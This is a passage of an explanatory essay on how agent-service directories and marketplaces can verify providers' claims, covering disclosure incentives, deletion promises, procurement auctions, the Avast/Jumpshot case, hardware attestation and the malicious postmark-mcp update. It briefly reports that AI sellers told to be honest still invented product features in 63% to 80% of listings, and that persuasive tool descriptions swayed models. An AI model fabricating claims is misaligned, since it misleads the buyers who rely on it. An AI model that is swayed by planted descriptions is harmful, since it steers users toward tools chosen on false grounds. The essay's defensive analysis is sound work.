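| 70%, 60% and 50% | 60% | The 70% provider |
| 60% and 50% | 55% | The 60% provider |
| 50% | 50% | Nobody |

The last provider may as well leave the field blank, because buyers now know its rate either way. Buyers learn every provider's rate without the operator requiring disclosure.

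The process stops early if publishing is expensive. Suppose proving a success rate costs a provider as much as it would earn from eight extra percentage points of success. If the 60% provider stayed silent, buyers would take it for a 55% one, so proving its rate would gain it only five points. It therefore stays silent, and buyers can't tell it from the 50% provider. An operator that wants full disclosure should keep the cost of testing low.

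Disclosure also fails if buyers aren't suspicious enough. If they always expect 70% from a blank field, the 60% and 50% providers are better off leaving it blank. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but not lie. A second player guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more when the guess was high. Players usually revealed high numbers and hid low ones. The guessers didn't lower their guesses enough when the other player stayed silent, so players earned more by hiding low numbers. Guessers became more suspicious only after repeated feedback about the hidden numbers.

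In a second experiment by the same researchers, players had to report the number truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose a complicated report more than half the time and again benefited, because the guessers made mistakes reading it. A registry that requires disclosure should therefore also specify the format and units.

Apple's App Store provided a rough test of the theory outside the laboratory. At first, an existing app needed a label only when its developer next submitted an update, and until then its page read "No Details Provided". If users had treated that as a bad sign, developers with good practices would have hurried to add a label. In 2021, only 2.7% of apps adopted one voluntarily, according to an earlier study that Alsahdi and colleagues cite. Some of the other apps had probably been abandoned, but developers did not rush to add labels.

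A developer can make an AI agent stricter than a person about missing information by instructing it to treat a blank field as the worst possible value. It is safer to have ordinary code fill in that value before the model reads the listing, because the result then doesn't depend on the model following the instruction. This would work well for claims that the operator has verified.

Assuming the worst about blank fields would strengthen the incentive to lie when claims are unverified. A provider with a 50% success rate can write 90% as easily as it can leave the field blank. If buyers expect 70% from a blank field, the lie raises their estimate by 20 percentage points. If they assume the worst, 50%, the lie raises it by 40. The rule also hurts a new provider that doesn't know its success rate. The operator could offer that provider a test, or let it write "not yet measured" and compete for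 small jobs.

### What agent directories check

Directories of services for agents have so far adopted only some of the app stores' checks. The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, mainly checks who is publishing. A provider must prove that it controls the GitHub account or web domain in its listing's name, which stops a stranger from publishing under a bank's domain. At its launch, the registry also checked the format of each listing and removed spam and malicious software. It left security scans to the sites that host the code and to other directories that reuse its listings. A listing with a false success rate would pass all these checks.

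The makers of AI assistants set stricter rules for their own directories. When OpenAI began accepting apps for ChatGPT's directory in December 2025, it required developers to verify their identity, publish a privacy policy, and supply test cases for its reviewers. Descriptions had to match what a tool did and could not try to persuade the model to choose that tool over a competitor's. Anthropic's 2025 policy for Claude's directory also required accurate descriptions, a privacy policy, a test account, and annotations identifying tools that could change or delete data.

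OpenAI's ban on persuasion is a sensible response to the praise that swayed the models in Wang's experiments. It is also easier to enforce than a ban on false claims, because a reviewer can recognize "the best weather tool" as persuasion without testing any weather tools.

Both companies' reviews are weaker against a service that changes after approval. OpenAI required developers to make a new submission to change a tool's name or description. But many of these tools run on the provider's own servers, where the provider can change what they do without changing the listing. The developers of the 59,000 apps that Apple removed had to get their changes onto users' phones, whereas a remote service can start behaving differently within hours of its review. As with inference sellers, a directory should repeat its tests at random times and disguise them as ordinary use.

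The best test of a privacy label also doesn't work for remote services. Xiao and colleagues could record what data left a phone because the app ran on that phone. A directory can record what an agent sends to a remote tool's provider, but not what the provider does with it afterwards. The directory can still check whether the tool asks for more data than it needs. A weather tool that asks for the user's email address should fail that check, regardless of its privacy policy.

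## Claims nobody can check: a promise not to keep the user's data

A remote provider can promise to delete whatever users send it, but its answers will look the same whether or not it deletes the data. Suppose a translation service spends $1.00 on each call and can earn $0.50 by keeping the document, perhaps by selling it or training a model on it. The translation is worth $3.00 to the user, who loses $0.80 on average if the provider keeps the document. The user never learns which provider caused the loss.

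### Why no payment can reward the promise

The operator can base a payment on anything it observes, including the listing, the translation, response times, ratings and complaints. Suppose none of these depends on whether the provider keeps the document. A provider with a given listing then expects the same payment, T, either way, after any bonuses, fines and lost stakes:

profit per call if it deletes = T − $1.00

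profit per call if it keeps = T − $1.00 + $0.50

Keeping the document earns 50 cents more, whatever T is. A higher payment raises both profits equally.

Some providers might delete documents anyway, out of principle or because they have no buyer for the data. The operator can't identify them by paying a bonus to everyone who promises deletion, because a provider that keeps documents can make the same promise and collect the same bonus. Rewarding the promise with extra work is no better, because each extra job is worth 50 cents more to a provider that keeps the data than to one that deletes it.

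The operator can get truthful answers only by giving less work to the providers that delete documents. Suppose it offers 40 jobs at $1.20 to a provider that promises deletion and 100 jobs at $1.05 to one that admits keeping documents. A provider that deletes them earns $8 by promising and $5 by not promising. One that keeps them earns $28 by promising and $55 by admitting it. Both types therefore tell the truth, but most of the documents go to the providers that keep them. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) states the general rule that, when sellers' costs rise with their quality, no truthful scheme can give a better seller a higher chance of being hired than a worse one.

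The proof fails if cheated users complain more often than others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulate a market whose operator never learns whether a listing is true and penalizes sellers only when complaints exceed the usual level of mistaken ones. If 40% of cheated buyers complain and 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, a seller that cheats half its buyers draws complaints from 22.5% of them, which is easy to distinguish from the 5% an honest seller would draw. But if users can't tell that a provider kept their documents, they complain at the same 5% rate as other users, and the operator imposes no penalty. Yang and colleagues also found that AI sellers told to be honest still invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings under competitive pressure.

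*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) lists costly signals, screening and reputation as economists' usual remedies for hidden quality, and notes that current agent protocols include none of them. Adding them wouldn't help with this promise. A signal works when it costs a good seller less than a bad one, but an expensive certificate that anyone can buy costs both providers the same, and the provider that keeps documents has an extra 50 cents a call to pay for it.

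### Why the cheapest bid is often the worst

A price auction makes matters worse by favoring the provider that breaks its promise. Under a second-price rule, a provider that deletes documents bids its cost of $1.00. A provider that has the same cost but keeps the documents bids $0.50, because it expects to make the other $0.50 from the data. It wins, receives the other provider's bid of $1.00, and makes a profit of $0.50.

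More competition makes the auction more likely to pick a provider that keeps documents. Suppose ten providers bid and each has a 20% chance of being one that keeps documents. The auction picks an honest provider only if all ten are honest, which happens 11% of the time.

| | Lowest bid wins | Random choice at $1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner keeps the document | 89% | 20% |
| Average price | $0.69 | $1.00 |
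| User's average gain | $1.60 | $1.84 |

The auction's one advantage is that when two or more dishonest providers compete, the price falls to $0.50, so the user gets the value of the data back as a discount. A user who loses less than about 45 cents when a provider keeps a document would prefer the auction.

*Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2022) derives a compromise in which the operator sets a minimum bid and chooses at random among the bidders who offer it. In the paper's example, each of two suppliers has a cost c that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. The product is worth 4c − 2c² to the buyer, so suppliers with lower costs provide a less valuable product.

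| Minimum bid | Buyer's average gain | Total gain, including the suppliers' |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary auction) | $0.33 | $0.67 |
| $0.75 | $0.37 | $0.77 |
| $1.00 (always a random choice) | $0.33 | $0.83 |

The best minimum price for the buyer is 75 cents. Below that, a lower price is too likely to mean a worse product. Zhang extends the result to cases where this happens in the middle of the price range. The operator then forbids bids in that middle range, and suppliers who would have bid there move up to the next permitted price.

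Italian public contracts offer some evidence for this approach. Lopomo and colleagues cite work by Francesco Decarolis on auctions that excluded unusually low bids and so chose the winner almost at random. Contracts awarded this way tended to have fewer delays and cost overruns than those that went to the lowest bidder. However, a minimum price only stops the auction from favoring dishonest providers and doesn't identify them.

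### Fines when checks sometimes work

If checks occasionally catch a provider keeping documents, a fine can deter this when the fine times the chance of detection exceeds the gain from keeping the documents. The same condition applies to a stake. But the operator can't collect more than the provider has.

A provider that handles 10 million calls gains $5 million by keeping the documents. If it has only $1 million in assets, and its owners have already withdrawn the profits, the operator can't deter it even by catching it every time.

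| Calls before the check | Gain | Chance of detection needed, with $1 million to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50,000 | More than 5% |
| 1 million | $500,000 | More than 50% |
| 10 million | $5 million | No chance is high enough |

An operator can therefore improve deterrence by limiting how many calls a provider handles between checks. With a 10% chance of detection and $1 million to collect from a provider that is caught, the limit would be just under 200,000 calls. This limit would constrain a popular service, but it would burden honest providers less than the alternative, a $50 million deposit for 10 million calls.

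Large fines also affect who wins the work. Suppose the operator fines violators $60 million and catches one in ten. A company that can pay the fine expects to lose $6 million by keeping the data from 10 million calls, so it deletes the data. A company with $1 million expects to lose only $100,000, so it keeps the data and can bid 49 cents a call lower. Lopomo and colleagues describe the same pattern in research on bankruptcy, where the bidders most likely to default bid most aggressively. The operator should check that a provider can pay the fine before letting it bid.

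### When only some lies are possible

Checks may also rule out some false claims and leave others possible. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked when an operator in this position can rely on truthful reports. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, sets out their main example, which fits three providers with different retention periods:

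| What the provider does | What its evidence allows it to claim |
|---|---|
| Keeps documents for a year | A year or 30 days |
| Keeps documents for 30 days | 30 days or immediate deletion |
| Deletes documents immediately | Immediate deletion |

All three providers want approval to handle medical records, but the operator wants to approve only the one that deletes data after 30 days and the one that deletes it immediately. If the operator approves everyone who claims 30 days or less, the one-year provider will claim 30 days and be approved. If it approves only those who claim immediate deletion, the 30-day provider will make that claim falsely and be approved, while the one-year provider can't make it. The second rule approves the right providers, but only because one of them lies. No rule can approve the right providers and keep all three truthful, because it would have to approve a claim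 of 30 days, which the one-year provider can also make.

This is how the revelation principle fails when evidence limits what providers can say. Green and Laffont showed that it holds under a "nested range condition", which requires that if one provider can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, then the first can also pass as the third. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) studies one such setting, in which people can hide good evidence but can't fabricate it. According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), finding the operator's best rule when the condition fails is NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, so no known method is sure to find it quickly in a large market.

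Strausz solves this by asking for the claim and the evidence separately. The 30-day provider truthfully reports 30 days, then presents the evidence for immediate deletion, which the one-year provider can't obtain. A registry could do the same by letting providers state their real retention period and requiring a particular certificate for approval.

The deletion promise is harder to check because a provider that keeps documents can do everything that an honest one can. *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2019) studies tests that catch a false claim only some of the time, and assumes that anyone can fail on purpose. It borrows an example from Myerson: a good pianist can play badly, but a bad pianist can't play well. A test can therefore identify skill, but deleting a file takes no skill, so a provider can delete everything while an inspector watches and go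 back to keeping copies afterwards.

### How Avast broke its promise

Avast makes antivirus software and browser extensions that it advertised as protecting users' privacy. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 *Complaint*, Avast said that its extensions blocked "annoying tracking cookies that collect data on your browsing activities" and that its desktop software would "shield your privacy".

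From 2014 to January 2020, Avast collected its users' browsing histories, and its subsidiary Jumpshot sold them to more than 100 customers. The data could include every page a person visited, the exact time, and the person's city. Avast removed some identifying details first, but most of the data feeds kept a permanent identifier for each browser, so buyers could follow one person from site to site. The advertising group Omnicom agreed to pay about $2 million a year for a product that included every click by half of Jumpshot's users in six countries. Jumpshot earned tens of millions of dollars. It never deleted any data, and by the end it held more than eight petabytes.

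Some of Avast's contracts forbade buyers from identifying users, but according to the complaint, Jumpshot never audited the buyers. Avast described the sales in a 2015 post on its user forum but wrongly said that buyers received only aggregated results.

In October 2019, the security researcher Wladimir Palant showed that Avast's extensions were sending browsing histories to the company. Outsiders could observe this collection because the extensions ran on users' computers, but they could not observe the sales, which happened elsewhere. The sales became widely known in January 2020, when Motherboard and PCMag published an investigation based on leaked documents. Avast announced on 30 January that it would close Jumpshot, after the FTC had issued a formal demand for information.

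In February 2024, the FTC announced a $16.5 million settlement with Avast. It required the company to delete the data and anything Jumpshot had built from it, and banned Avast from selling browsing data from its products for advertising. Avast said it disagreed with the allegations, according to SecurityWeek. The FTC notified about 3.7 million people who had bought the software, and in December 2025 it began sending nearly $15.3 million to the 103,152 who had filed valid claims, or about $148 each.

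The settlement was probably smaller than Jumpshot's revenue, though the complaint doesn't give its profits. The delay reduced the penalty further, since at 5% annual interest, $16.5 million paid in 2024 was worth only about $11.7 million in 2017, halfway through the sales. Avast also lost Jumpshot's business and some of its reputation, which may have hurt it more than the settlement. But a company that expected only the settlement, and thought it had a fair chance of avoiding even that, would have found the sales worthwhile.

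### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation gives an honest provider evidence that a dishonest one may be unable to produce. The service runs in protected memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user's agent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program experts have examined. If the fingerprints match, the agent encrypts the document so that only that program can open it.

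A provider that alters the program to copy documents can't produce the approved fingerprint, so the proof about payments no longer applies. The operator can then restrict sensitive work to providers that pass the check.

However, the fingerprint identifies the program without showing that it deletes anything. Somebody has to read the published code to check that it does, and confirm that this code produces the same fingerprint. The guarantee also stops applying once the document leaves the protected memory. If the translation program sends difficult passages to another company's model, that company can keep them unless it offers attestation too.

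Physical attacks are a particular concern because the provider usually controls the building where the machine stands. TEE.fail, an attack described in October 2025, used less than $1,000 of equipment to read memory traffic on recent Intel and AMD servers. It recovered secret keys, including some that Intel machines use to sign attestations. A provider with those keys could forge attestations. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an established cloud company runs the machines and the provider has no physical access to them.

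### Audits and lawsuits

An auditor can examine a provider's code, servers and contracts, but the provider can keep a copy of the data somewhere the auditor never looks. The settlement with Avast requires regular reviews by an independent assessor (Stein, 2024). Such reviews will probably work better against sales of data than against a provider's private use of it. Jumpshot's sales to its 100 customers left contracts and payments that an accountant could have traced, but a provider that trains its own model on users' documents has no outside customer and so creates no sales records.

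An operator can also plant decoys, as owners of mailing lists have long done. It sends each provider documents containing email addresses that appear nowhere else, then waits for messages. If one address in 100 eventually receives a message after a sale, 300 decoys have about a 95% chance of exposing the seller. This method catches only providers that sell the data to buyers who email the people in it, and the evidence may take months to appear.

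Legal penalties can be much larger than anything a marketplace could collect. If Avast breaks the FTC's order, it may have to pay up to $51,744 for each violation, as much as the translation service would gain by keeping about 103,000 documents. A penalty that large could deter a company with enough assets to pay, even if violations are rarely detected. But it applies only to companies already under an order, and it would do little to deter an anonymous provider abroad. For services that handle sensitive data, a marketplace should accept only verified companies that a court can reach.

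### Sending less data

An agent can also reduce what a dishonest provider stands to gain. Suppose it removes names and account numbers before sending a document, and the value of keeping the document falls from 50 cents to one cent. The gain from 10 million calls drops from $5 million to $100,000. A provider with $1 million in assets now has a reason to keep its promise if the chance of detection exceeds 10%, whereas before no check could have deterred it.

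An agent can easily withhold sensitive data from a weather lookup, which needs a city but not the user's exact address. This is much harder for a contract review, because the reviewer has to read the sensitive terms. The agent might run such tasks on the user's own machine, even if that means using a weaker model.

Removing names may not be enough. Avast's data remained valuable because one identifier connected all of a person's visits. An agent should therefore avoid giving a provider the same account number or network address on every call. It could also divide unrelated tasks among several providers, but this helps only if they don't pool their records.

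*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) separates what an AI agent can do from what it is permitted to do. An operator can enforce permissions even when it can't observe conduct, as Apple does when its headset withholds raw gaze data from apps. Similarly, a registry could give a translation tool only the text to be translated.

### Providers that change after approval

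In September 2025, the security company Koi reported a harmful update to postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server that let agents send email. The first 15 versions worked normally, but the next one added a line of code that secretly copied every message to its developer's address. Researchers could find that line only because the software ran on users' machines.

A perfect review before approval wouldn't have prevented this. In Tian's model, too, knowing everything about an agent beforehand doesn't generally produce the ideal outcome if its later actions remain hidden.

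Changes are especially harmful when a provider stores data, because they can affect calls users have already made. A translation service that lowers its quality harms only future customers. One that has kept 10 million documents "for quality control" can sell them all after a change of owner or policy and earn $5 million at once. In early 2014, Avast rebranded Jumpshot, a former antivirus company, as an analytics business. According to the complaint, it later sold data it had already collected from existing users without notifying them. Retention rules should therefore apply to old data as well as new and bind anyone who buys the company.

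Attestation can detect changes to the program if the agent checks the fingerprint on every connection. Any update produces a new fingerprint, and the agent can refuse to send documents until someone has reviewed the new code. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI features for Apple devices, works roughly this way. Apple publishes the software for inspection, and a device will send data only to servers running a published version. This takes a lot of work when updates are frequent, because every update needs a review, including security fixes.

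Without attestation, the operator needs repeated audits, as with inference sellers, and a deposit that it holds until a broken promise would probably have been discovered. Avast sold user data for six years. Holding a $5 million deposit that long at 5% simple interest costs $1.5 million, or 15 cents for each of 10 million calls. An honest provider would have to add that to its price, and the deposit would be enough to deter a dishonest provider only if the operator were certain to catch it.
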